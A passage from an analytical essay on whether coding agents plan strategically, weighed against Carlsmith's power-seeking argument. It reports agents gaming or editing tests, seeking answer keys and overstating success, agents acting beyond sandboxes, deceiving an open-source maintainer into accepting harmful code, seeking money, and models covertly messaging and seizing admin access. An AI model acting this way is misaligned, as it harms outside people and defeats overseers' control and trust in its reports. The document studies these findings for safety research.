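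*FeatureArc* (2026) gives more reason to doubt that agents foresee the effects of their code. Agents in this benchmark add features in stages, so errors in one stage can cause problems in the next, and hidden tests check the results. The agents rarely noticed their earlier errors. When a stage ended with the agent's own test passing, the code passed the hidden tests only 52.7% of the time. Among attempts at the same task and stage, the code passed the hidden tests almost as often when the agent's own test had failed at the end (47.9%) as when it had passed (52.9%).

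These results count against the view that coding agents accurately model everything their edits affect. They also count against the view that agents succeed through feedback, because the feedback agents arranged for themselves was so uninformative. But *FeatureArc* also found that agents' tests could address every requirement and still miss what the specification asked for. An agent might therefore predict perfectly what its code will do and still be wrong about what the developer wants.

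### Coding agents in unfamiliar games

Habit is less likely to explain success in an environment with unfamiliar rules. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games that begin without instructions, so the player has to discover what each action does and how to win. Every action counts towards the score, so trial and error is penalised in a way that it usually isn't in a repository. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's Codex on the 25 public games to find out whether an explicit model of the game helps.

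All the agents had to keep a written description of how they thought the game worked. Some also had to write and maintain a program that simulated it. Another version of the agent had to repeatedly simplify its program and replay its past actions in it to check whether the results matched exactly. Scores run up to 100 and depend on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it takes compared with people.

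| Model and reasoning effort | Written description | Description and program | Program with simplification and checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 74.8 |

Requiring a program helped in only one of the four settings. The version that also simplified and checked its program did best every time, but its token use, as Rodionov measured it, was 1.8 to 3.3 times that of the version with only a description. Using a stronger language model or allowing it more reasoning often made a bigger difference than any of these requirements.

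In a later experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning effort, the agent with only a written description completed all 183 levels in 10,111 actions, 41% fewer than the human baseline of 17,135. An agent that relied on trial and error would presumably have used far more. This suggests that the agent was predicting the results of its actions, in an environment where it had little chance to learn the right habits beforehand.

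GPT-5.6 Sol may have seen the games in training, though, because it came out after they became public. Rodionov hid the games' names from the agents, but a model could still recognise a game from its appearance. Each version also played each game only once in each setting, and some runs went badly wrong for no obvious reason, so the smaller differences between versions may be due to chance.

The comparison shows that a capable agent doesn't need a separate, permanent simulator to act efficiently in these games. That counts against looking for a coding agent's world model only in the files it writes or the parts its developers have added. The comparison doesn't show how well an agent would do without a model, because all the agents kept a description of the game, and those that didn't have to maintain a simulator could still write short Python programs to test ideas.

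The written descriptions would make it fairly easy to test whether the agents use their models. A researcher could change one rule in an agent's description partway through a game, remove the evidence for the original rule from the agent's record, and see whether its next actions follow the false rule. If they did, the agent would be choosing its actions based on what the description predicts.

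## Whether planning in software stays within software

A move in the ARC-AGI-3 games that Rodionov used, like a move in Go, changes only the game. An edit to the invoicing software's date function, by contrast, eventually changes the date on an invoice that a customer opens, and the customer's complaint may become the agent's next task. So if coding agents choose edits by predicting their effects, it matters whether those predictions include effects outside the software.

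People who doubt that an agent's planning stays within software can point out that a software environment has no firm edge. This could mean any of three things:

1. Actions in the environment affect things outside it, and things outside affect the environment.
2. The agent knows about things outside the environment.
3. The agent uses that knowledge when it chooses plans.

A payroll program affects thousands of people without containing any information about how they would react to being paid late. A language model editing the program can describe their reactions in detail and still choose its edits without using that knowledge. Strategic awareness depends on the models a system plans with, so the only directly relevant claim is that an agent uses its knowledge of the world outside the software to choose plans.

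### What a repository reaches

The agent's task in the invoicing repository probably came from an issue, a description of a problem written by a customer or colleague. The software needs passwords and keys to read the order database and send email, and anyone who can run the software can often use those credentials too. When the tests pass, a deployment script may put the new version into use before anyone has looked at it. The tests run on computers the company rents by the hour, and a number in a settings file may determine how many.

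Money, computing capacity and access to other systems are forms of power in the sense relevant to the argument, and ordinary commands run in a repository like this one can reach them.

An agent could also gain power through skill at software alone. Carlsmith's list of tasks that bring significant power includes hacking. Several others, such as persuasion and political strategy, involve dealing with people, but much hacking requires only files, commands and their output.

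The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measured this skill on a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) covers the results, which AISI published in December 2026. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, gained administrator control of the network's research section in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 12 successes for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

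The models had some advantages. AISI had turned off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. More importantly here, AISI set administrator control as the objective. The results show that the models can gain this kind of power when asked, but not that they would recognise it as a useful step towards another goal.

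AISI also ran the test with the internet off, so people can give a software environment a boundary. That boundary consists of settings and other programs, which people sometimes get wrong, whereas the edge of a Go board is part of the rules of Go. In 2026, tests at several organisations affected real systems. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the causes differed: OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta had connected tests to the internet by accident, and AISI had allowed internet access on purpose in an earlier test.

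Software's connections to the outside world affect how much harm an agent could do, whether or not it plans to, but they don't show that the agent has a model of that world. Similarly, a mistake in a spreadsheet can cost a bank millions without the spreadsheet having a model of banking.

### What a coding agent knows about the outside

Developers can't easily keep a language model as ignorant of the outside world as AlphaGo is. Carlsmith's point that systems learn about their situation from internet text applies even to text that programmers write. Bug reports mention angry customers, missed deadlines and the cost of renting computers. A model trained only on software repositories would still learn a good deal about companies and the people who work in them.

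Knowing how companies work in general doesn't tell an agent who is running it, but it may be able to find out. In April 2026, AISI described putting an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs safely. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. AISI was investigating what agents could learn about their surroundings, so the result is better evidence of what an agent can find out than of what it would try to find out during a repair.

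There is also some evidence that agents do this without being prompted. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4.6 on finding information online and found that the model sometimes worked out which test it was taking and looked for the answers. Anthropic documented 18 attempts, two of which succeeded. The model had evidently inferred that the people testing it had an answer key, and acted on that inference.

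### Passing the tests without doing the task

The best-known evidence that coding agents consider things outside the task comes from studies in which they pass the tests without doing what the developer wanted. Researchers often call this reward hacking.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the tests in existing coding tasks so that no correct program could pass them. They either changed one expected result or added a second test that contradicted an existing one. In the invoicing example, this would be like specifying that 05/12/2026 means 5 December but testing for 12 May. They told the agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so an agent could pass only by breaking its instructions.

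OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the repository tasks in which one expected test result had been changed, and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the single-function tasks with one changed result. To pass, Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including code that recognised a test and returned its expected result.

The rates depended heavily on the circumstances. These are GPT-5's results on the repository tasks with contradictory tests:

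| Circumstances | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Strict instructions, which told the agent to stop and explain if a test was wrong | 54% |
| Looser instructions | 66% |
| Strict instructions and the option of handing the task to a person | 9% |
| Tests hidden from the agent | Near 0% |

On the single-function tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 92% under the loosest instructions and 1% under the strictest. The loosest instructions told it to follow the specification and also to pass all the tests, so an agent that gamed the tests was still following part of its instructions. Some of these passes may have come more from confusing instructions than from indifference to them.

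METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports similar behaviour on tasks METR hadn't made impossible. OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring in 0.7% of runs on one set of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR suggests this may be because the model could see the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, though those tasks may also have been harder.

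On one task, METR tried different instructions, with 20 runs for each. Rogero reproduces the results. The model planned to game the task in 80% of runs, both under the original instructions and when METR added a request not to cheat. The rate was 95% when METR asked it to use only methods the designer probably intended, and 70% when METR told it that the work would help research on Alzheimer's disease. With so few runs, the differences could be due to chance, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour.

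Newer models still cheat. According to Rogero, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of runs on an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it examined sometimes broke the rules of its hacking exercises. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. AISI saw no clear trend with capability and thinks the details of training matter more. The studies count different things as cheating, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

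### A model of people or only of tests

An agent that changes an expected date in a test file needs to predict only that the test will then pass, and a model of files and tests is enough for that. Rodney, the UNIX program that might rename a file instead of finding it, had no model of people. These results therefore don't establish that agents understand their evaluators or are trying to fool them.

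We would expect test-gaming from a planner that models only the software environment and aims only to pass the tests. The only difference such a planner can represent between correcting the date function and changing the test is that one takes fewer steps. High rates of test-gaming are therefore decent evidence that agents pursue test results, but weak evidence about whether they consider people when they plan.

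After o3 produced a plan to game one of the tasks, METR asked it whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" 10 times out of 10. The model could therefore identify the conflict, at least when asked. METR concludes that such models seem misaligned with the user's goals rather than unable to understand them.

The agent's knowledge of the user might have failed to affect the plan for two reasons. The agent may not have consulted that knowledge when it chose the plan, or it may have consulted it but given the user's wishes no weight because only the score mattered. The agent's behavior looks the same in both cases, but the implications for the power-seeking argument are very different. An agent that never consults its knowledge of people while working is planning narrowly, whereas one that consults it and cares only about the score has a broad model and a flawed objective,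 which is the combination Carlsmith worries about.

GPT-5's response to the option of handing a task to a person is hard to interpret for a similar reason. It may have understood that a person could correct the faulty test, or it may have treated the option as another acceptable way to finish, as Ark's model does when it chooses the action "finish". The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

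A better experiment would change a fact about people that affects whether gaming the test would work. The developer of the invoicing software could tell the agent in some runs that she will reject any change to the test files, and in others that she will accept whatever passes. If the agent edits the test only when she would accept it, then its choice depends on a prediction about her. (It might also have learned to behave well whenever someone mentions a review, so she would need to vary the wording.)

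Rogero describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. They trained versions of o3 to hold particular beliefs about what users and developers wanted and what the grading program would reward, then looked at cases where the two conflicted. The model strongly favoured what the grading program would reward, increasingly so as its original training progressed. So o3's beliefs about the grader affected what it did. The grader, though not a person, is outside the repository, so this is some evidence that the world models used in choosing plans extend beyond the files.

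Agents also mislead people in ordinary use. Rogero cites an analysis of real coding sessions by the research organisation Transluce, which found that agents overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work at high rates. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained severe cases. An agent that overstates its success could be predicting that the user will be satisfied, or it could be writing the kind of confident summary that usually ends a coding task.

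### Plans that depended on people

Agents' behaviour in some of the 2026 incidents is harder to explain if they modelled only files and tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven AI models, with internet access on and some safeguards off. In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

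In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used invented identities to press one of them to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The agent was trying to solve the exercise, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

The plan could work only if the maintainer reacted in a particular way, so whatever the agent used to form it must have covered people's reactions. Habit could also explain the plan, since language models were presumably trained on many accounts of similar deceptions, but only if the habit included finding out about particular people and adapting to what they did. A habit like that would do much of what we wanted a model to do.

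AISI can't say how far the agent believed the maintainer was real. The answer matters a great deal for judging what the agent was willing to do, but less for judging whether it planned on a model of people, since a plan to persuade a fictional maintainer also depends on knowing how maintainers behave.

Anthropic has studied a related set of incidents in more detail. Four of its models gained access to real companies' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but they did. Mythos 5 published harmful code in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes these all belonged to security companies that install new software in isolation to inspect it. At one point, the model looked for money to pay for something its plan required. When that failed, it found a free alternative.

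The search for money is close to what the instrumental convergence hypothesis describes. The goal of the exercise was to retrieve secret information, and money was useful only as a means to that goal. Training may have included tasks that rewarded looking for money, but the simplest explanation is that the model had learned what money is for and used that knowledge to choose its next step.

Anthropic then tested what the model's choices depended on by restarting it from points in the record and changing the evidence about whether the outside systems were real. In replays that began just before the model committed to publishing the code, stronger evidence that the systems were real raised the share in which it wrote that they might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the rate at which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. When the researchers added a line stating that the system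 was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The model's statements about the world were therefore a poor guide to what determined its actions. Ordinary signs that the environment was real may not have affected its choice, because the plan would work equally well in a simulation. In five places in the original record, the model remarked that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated, though never when it was considering a harmful step. We can't easily tell whether an agent is ignoring a fact or the fact makes no difference to it.

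Other results suggest that the model did ignore some of what it knew. The researchers showed each piece of output from the incident, by itself, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described incoming evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions. This is similar to the earlier example of the person who knows about the office keys but never thinks of them while working on a spreadsheet.

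The model also tended to continue with what it was already doing. When the researchers reminded it which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. An agent that compared the outcomes of its options afresh at each turn would have little reason to treat the same instruction so differently. It seems more likely that planning and habit both contributed, and that earlier steps in the record raised the chance of similar steps.

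The replays are limited because another model invented the systems' responses in the longer ones, and the researchers relied on language models to classify most of the results. Anthropic also found differences between its own models. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to proceed. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that it lacked permission, so its knowledge of what people had permitted affected its choice.

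Together, the incidents give fairly good evidence that some agents draw on knowledge of people and money when it helps with a software task. These agents used their knowledge of the consequences for other people much less reliably. Strategic awareness requires only the knowledge that helps with the task, so an agent can have it and still be careless about whom it harms.

Rogero also describes an episode more clearly connected to power. For over two months, models that OpenAI was training used an internal software system to pass messages to one another, and they eventually gained administrator control of it. OpenAI removed this access in July 2026, but within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. These models actually gained the kind of access that the earlier table used as an invented example of what a wider model would make useful. Rogero's short account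 doesn't make clear whether they sought it because it is useful in general or came upon it while looking for ways to raise their scores.

### When training on code changes other behaviour

Training a language model on code can change how it behaves outside software, which is another reason to think that software has no sharp boundary. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who gave language models further training on answers containing insecure code. The models then wrote insecure code and also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. The harmful answers didn't appear when the training used secure code or presented the insecure code as educational.

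Learning to game tests can have a similar effect. According to Rogero, Anthropic found in 2025 that models that learned to do this became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. The researchers had more success when they told the model during training that gaming the tests was acceptable.

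In both cases, what the model learned depended on how the training presented the code as well as the code itself. Insecure code in a security lesson doesn't suggest anything bad about its author, and neither does gaming a test with permission. One plausible explanation is that the models learned something about the character they were supposed to be, and then behaved like that character in other settings.

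In these results, narrow training loosened constraints on behaviour unrelated to the task, whereas Drexler thought that optimising a system harder for a bounded task tightens the constraints on what it does. The results count against a simple version of the view that training on a bounded task produces bounded behaviour.

Training on code can change a model's behavior elsewhere, but this isn't yet evidence about planning, because a tendency can spread without any comparison of outcomes. A person who gets used to swearing at work may start swearing at home without planning to. A model that gives a toxic answer to a cooking question after training on insecure code seems similar, since the answer serves no objective that we can identify. The training changed the language model as a whole, so its effects appeared in many places, but this doesn't show what the model takes into account when it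 edits a file.

Sabotage of safety research could be different, because it might help a model keep a flawed objective. Researchers would need to check whether the sabotage depends on its usefulness for that purpose. If a model sabotages research that would change its objectives but leaves equally accessible research on other subjects alone, planning becomes a better explanation than a general tendency to behave badly.

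### How often a coding task needs any of this

Someone who thinks software planning is narrow can accept most of these findings but reply that they come from unusual tasks. Most coding tasks are like the date repair, in which the agent didn't need money, made-up identities or a theory of how the developer would react.

The figures partly support this reply. Agents in AISI's exercise stayed within its bounds in 112 of 122 runs, and o3 gamed fewer than one in a hundred runs on the larger of METR's collections. The incidents at AISI and Anthropic both happened in exercises where hacking was the assigned task. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It found that its models pursued nothing beyond their assigned exercises and sometimes tried to stop the task. It also searched roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly from training and testing, and found no other case as severe.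 But that search began by looking for signs of internet access, so it gives little evidence of how often agents in a closed environment use what they know about people.

Agents seem to draw on their wider knowledge mainly when the ordinary route to finishing a task fails, which is a difficulty for the narrow view. Zhong and colleagues made their tasks impossible. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the exercise, although agents in other runs went beyond it even when they had what they needed. Rogero cites a benchmark on which models that behaved well on standard tasks sometimes began gaming harder versions. If this pattern is real, agents' planning is narrow because their tasks are easy enough, which isn't why AlphaGo's is narrow. Their planning will then be narrow less often as developers give them harder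 work.

Developers can also influence this. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But AISI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra attempted similar attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Neither result shows whether the better-behaved models have less knowledge, use it less, or are less willing to take the actions it makes possible.

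Another point in favour of the narrow view is that the agents in the AISI and Anthropic incidents used their knowledge of people to finish an exercise, and Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond that. Another part of Carlsmith's test is whether a system could work out what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. An agent that can predict how a maintainer will respond to pressure could probably work that out too. The incidents don't show whether it would use that prediction in a plan, because the exercises didn't require it to.

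## Whether agentic planning is a matter of degree

Some agents in the 2026 incidents planned around how people would react, but made little use of clear signs that the systems they were attacking were real. It is hard to give a yes-or-no answer to whether such agents have strategic awareness.

Carlsmith writes that similarity to human planning "comes along a multi-dimensional spectrum", which reflects how sophisticated and flexible a system's models and plans are, and that strategic awareness "comes in degrees". Yet he gives a probability of 65% to his first premise, that people will be able to build APS systems by 2070, which makes sense only if a system either is an APS system or isn't.

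A property can vary by degree and still have a justified threshold. Children's heights vary continuously, but a fairground ride operator can turn away anyone under 1.2 metres because, for example, the safety bar doesn't hold smaller children. One could look for a similarly justified threshold for planning. One could instead treat the power-seeking argument as better supported when the degree of planning is higher, or replace the single scale with a profile of each system across several dimensions.

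### A threshold set by what planning predicts

On the threshold reading, a system plans in the relevant sense once it plans robustly enough to justify predicting that it will seek power when power would serve a flawed objective. This reading is closest to Carlsmith's text, given how he tried to define his terms.

The threshold may depend on the kind of power. We might expect an agent that understands its time limit to extend it if that would help it pass the tests. But if the agent doesn't understand the company's administrator, we have no reason to expect it to persuade the administrator to give it access to the order database.

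The threshold is also unclear. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that a rock has too little goal-directedness to cause a disaster, while a perfect maximiser of some goal may have enough. How much is needed is an empirical question, and until someone investigates it, we can't infer from market pressure towards goal-directedness that AI systems will become goal-directed enough to be dangerous. Carlsmith has a similar difficulty with advanced capabilities. He hasn't heard of a capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for risk, and he doubts that one exists, so he chose to include some systems that may be too weak to threaten anyone.

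### Support that rises with degree

Someone could drop the threshold and say that the argument applies more strongly the more a system plans. Grace describes a spectrum that begins with a thermostat. A thermostat with a better algorithm and one that also controls the windows are further along. Near the far end, a system upgrades your house, pays for research and builds a mining empire, all to keep your room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

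An invented example shows what a strict threshold could miss.

| Degree of planning | Number of systems | Chance that each seeks power | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60 | 1% | 0.6 |
| Moderate | 30 | 5% | 1.5 |
| Strong | 10 | 30% | 3.0 |

We should expect about 5.1 of these 100 systems to seek power. If we counted only the strong planners, we would expect 3 and miss about 40% of the cases. Carlsmith accepts that his argument has this kind of gap. He calls his estimate a lower bound, partly because systems that don't qualify as APS systems might also seek power. He says he would probably add a percentage point or two to his original 5% for scenarios that don't fit all his premises.

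The chance of power-seeking may not rise steadily as planning improves, though. *Agency from a causal perspective*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the example of GPS navigation systems, which are somewhat goal-directed but show no drive to preserve themselves. If engineers gave one better traffic forecasts and longer routes, it would plan better but be no closer to resisting being switched off, because its model would have to include the switch for it to do that. How much power-seeking we should expect therefore depends on which aspects of planning improve.

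### Profiles instead of a single score

The philosopher Leonard Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes agency along five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness is the tendency to seek certain outcomes in many situations. In its more demanding form, the system works out which action has the best expected outcome.
- Autonomy is the ability to start acting without a prompt and to rely on what one has learned.
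- Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without help.
- Planning is the ability to make decisions that depend on one another and to look far ahead.
- Intentionality is the ability to act for reasons, which may require reflecting on them.

On this account, it isn't always meaningful to ask which of two systems has more agency. Dung says that one system literally has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Otherwise, each may be more of an agent than the other in some respects.

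In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) score four systems on four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5. Two of these are goal complexity, which is how far a system can break a goal into parts and balance them, and generality, which is the range of tasks it can do.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
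| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

By Dung's rule, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has more agency than AlphaGo, because it matches AlphaGo on autonomy and scores higher on everything else. But neither Claude nor the Waymo car has more agency than the other, because the car scores higher on autonomy and efficacy, while Claude scores higher on generality.

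Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that a system's profile changes when developers give it new tools or use it in a new setting. The invoicing agent would gain efficacy if the developer gave it the password to the order database, even though its language model stayed the same. A claim that "coding agents" plan to some degree is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the model, the scaffold and what the agent can access.

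Software is hard to place on their efficacy scale. They distinguish simulated environments, which people can often reset, from mediated ones, where a system affects the outside world only through people, and physical ones, where it acts on objects directly. A repository is easy to reset, like a simulation. But if a deployment script automatically puts the agent's edit into use, the edit changes real invoices without a person's involvement. Scoring the agent as working in a simulation would therefore underestimate what it can do.

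These scores also don't settle whether a system meets Carlsmith's planning condition. Autonomy is about how little people direct a system, and efficacy is about how much it can change its environment. Goal complexity is closer to planning, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest estimating it from the length of the tasks a system can reliably complete, compared with human performance. On this measure, a coding agent that finished a day's work through habit and feedback would score as well as one that finished the same work by predicting the effect of every edit.

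*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) offers a scale for the model itself, from association to intervention to counterfactual. In the invoicing example, an agent at the association level knows that swapped dates often go with a certain kind of code. At the intervention level, it can predict what would happen if it swapped the day and month. At the counterfactual level, it can also work out whether the American orders would have been right if it had added the date setting first. Carlsmith requires a model of how actions cause outcomes, so association isn't enough for him, but he doesn't seem to require counterfactuals.

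### Four planners compared

The next table compares a person planning a trip, one of Carlsmith's examples of human planning, with a self-driving car of the kind he described in 2021, a current coding agent, and MuZero. The entries are rough judgements.

| | MuZero | Self-driving car | Coding agent | Person planning a trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of the model | One game at a time | Roads and road users | Software, and sometimes people and money | Travel, money, other people and the traveller's own needs |
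| Accuracy | High for what decides the game | Good for nearby traffic, crude for the route | Good for short pieces of code, uneven elsewhere | Rough, especially about delays |
| Look-ahead | Many imagined moves | Seconds in traffic, hours on the map | Uncertain, though tasks can take hours | Weeks or months |
| Coping with novelty | New positions, but not new games without training | Unexpected traffic, sometimes with human help | Often good, even in some unfamiliar games | Good, as when an airline cancels a flight |
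| Use of the model in choice | Built into the search | Built into the route planning | Likely in some cases, but unreliable | Usual, though some steps are habit |

MuZero certainly uses its model, though that model covers very little. The coding agent's language model covers far more, but it is hard to tell when this knowledge affects the agent's choices, and the probe results are only weak evidence that the agent looks ahead.

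An average score would hide this difference. Suppose we scored each row from 0 to 5. A system that scored 0 for using its model and 5 on every other row would average 4, as would a system that scored 4 on every row. But the first system's excellent model would never lead it to seek power, because the model would have no effect on what it did. The second system might well seek power if its objectives were flawed.

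Weakness in some rows matters less. A traveller who is badly wrong about how often flights are late may still sensibly leave a day early. An agent needs only a crude understanding of money to see that having some would help it. Its model must cover the relevant kind of power and affect its choices, and it must look far enough ahead for that power to become useful. The model needn't be accurate about everything else.

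The profile and threshold readings therefore work best together. A profile describes what a system can do, and the threshold concerns whether those abilities justify expecting it to seek a particular kind of power in particular circumstances. A single degree of planning is a convenient summary when one system scores higher than another on every row of the profile, but a poor guide to risk when each scores higher on some rows.

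### Sliding between weak and strong concepts

If planning comes in degrees, people can easily use the word for a low degree at one point in an argument and a high degree at another. Carlsmith warns about mixing weaker and stronger concepts, a problem that is easiest to see with invented numbers.

Suppose 100 systems are planners under a loose definition, which requires only that they compare options using a model of some environment. Half of them also meet a strict definition, which requires a broad model that they use reliably. A fifth of the strict planners seek power, and none of the others do. The chance that a loose planner seeks power is then

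P(seeks power | loose) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

Suppose someone shows that a coding agent is a planner in the loose sense, adds that a fifth of planners seek power, and concludes that the agent has a 0.20 chance of seeking power. Each premise is true under some definition of "planner", but the one-fifth figure applies only to strict planners, so the conclusion is twice the correct answer of 0.10. If only a tenth of loose planners met the strict definition, the correct answer would be 0.02 and the mistake would overstate the risk tenfold.

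The calculation also depends on what share of the systems that meet only the loose definition seek power. If 4% of them did, the correct answer in the original case would be 0.12. This could happen if some narrow planners had picked up a habit during training of acquiring resources.

The same mistake can also make a system seem safer than it is. If only a tenth of the systems that meet the loose definition of planning seek power, applying that rate to a system known to meet the strict definition would underestimate its risk by half. Citing AlphaGo as a harmless planner makes a similar mistake without numbers. AlphaGo's record is good evidence about planners with narrow models but very weak evidence about planners with broad ones.

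Other critics have found similar shifts in meaning in arguments about AI risk. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* examines an argument that combines two claims: that superintelligent AI is possible and would be beyond human control, and that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. It objects that the claim about control assumes general intelligence, while the claim about goals assumes only instrumental intelligence, the ability to reason well in the service of a goal. If so, the two claims can't simply be combined.

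Grace raises a similar problem for "goal-directedness". Businesses have reason to want systems that pursue the goals people give them, but the kind of goal-directedness that makes almost any flawed goal dangerous may be much stronger, closer to always taking the action that best serves the goal. Grace imagines AI systems that make strategic plans and forecasts to help the retailer Walmart make money, but never try to manipulate everyone's brains, because they were designed to act like a shopkeeper rather than to maximise profit by any means. Users might prefer such systems, since a stronger maximiser would do more damage whenever they described their goals badly.

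This is a serious objection to moving straight from "useful agents will plan" to "useful agents will seek power". It is less damaging to Carlsmith's argument than to versions that rely on perfect maximisers, because his definition of a planner doesn't require maximising expected utility, so imperfect maximisers can still meet it.

Grace describes a much weaker system built from a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It might tidy a house reliably, but we shouldn't expect it to find strange new ways of doing so. At least some current agents have gone beyond this. Mythos 5, for example, found a free alternative to something it couldn't pay for. But it is still far from the system that builds a mining empire, and the argument requires an estimate of the risk at the degree of planning that current agents have.

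### Whether anyone could test a graded condition

A critic might say that the premise is impossible to test if planning is a matter of degree. A defender of the argument could say that any agent that seeks power planned to a sufficient degree, and that any agent that doesn't seek power didn't plan quite enough. Carlsmith's own wording offers some support for this complaint, since he doesn't think his premises are precise enough for a prediction market. He encourages others to make them more precise, but warns that too much precision could artificially exclude relevant scenarios.

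The complaint that matters of degree can't be tested is right about anyone who chooses the threshold after seeing the result. But they can be tested if the threshold comes first, just as doctors can decide what temperature calls for treatment before they measure a patient's fever. The same approach could work for planning if researchers can measure its separate dimensions.

Dung argues that researchers can assess a system's ability to plan. Sometimes they can do so from knowing how the system works. AlphaGo's search is evidence of planning, for example, and a chatbot that can't carry anything from one conversation to the next has little ability to plan over longer periods. In other cases, researchers can use experiments from animal psychology. In an outcome devaluation experiment, an animal such as a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the researchers then make that food unappealing.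 If the rat presses less before it can learn from pressing again, its behaviour evidently depends on what it expects to get. If it presses as much as before, it is probably acting from habit.

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes three dimensions of agency for language-model agents: how rigidly an agent keeps its preferences across tasks, how far it can work without human oversight, and how persistently it pursues a goal when its first approaches fail. A researcher could measure persistence by blocking one route after another and counting how many alternatives the agent tries. A high count wouldn't show that the agent predicted the results of each alternative, because an agent can also persist out of habit.

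A test of Carlsmith's condition should instead measure how strongly the agent's choices respond to the benefit it can expect. The developer of the invoicing software could set four versions of a task, in which extra time would raise the chance of passing by 0, 10, 20 or 40 percentage points. She would let the agent request more time but require it to write a tedious justification first, so that getting the time takes effort but doesn't break any rule. She would also give it enough information to work out how much the extra time would help.

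Suppose one agent requests more time in 5% of runs in every version of the test, while another requests it in 0%, 8%, 25% and 60% of runs as the benefit of extra time increases. We would expect the second pattern from an agent that compared outcomes, whereas the first agent seems to request time out of habit or at random. An agent in between would show a weaker trend. The developer could repeat the test with unfamiliar resources, and state beforehand how strong a trend would lead her to expect the agent to seek resources elsewhere.

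This would make her predictions falsifiable, which the critic says a graded condition can't do, though it wouldn't tell her the exact degree of planning at which agents become dangerous.

### Catastrophe without planning

Even if coding agents fell below every plausible threshold, they might still contribute to a catastrophe. Carlsmith's argument concerns misaligned power-seeking, and he leaves other routes out of his estimate, including AI systems that give power to the wrong people and systems that cause an existential catastrophe through misaligned behaviour other than power-seeking.

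People who misuse an agent can supply the plan themselves. A criminal who wanted control of a company's network could set that as the goal, as AISI did in its test, even if the agent could not have come up with the idea. The agent would need only advanced software skills, as long as the criminal understood what the control was good for.

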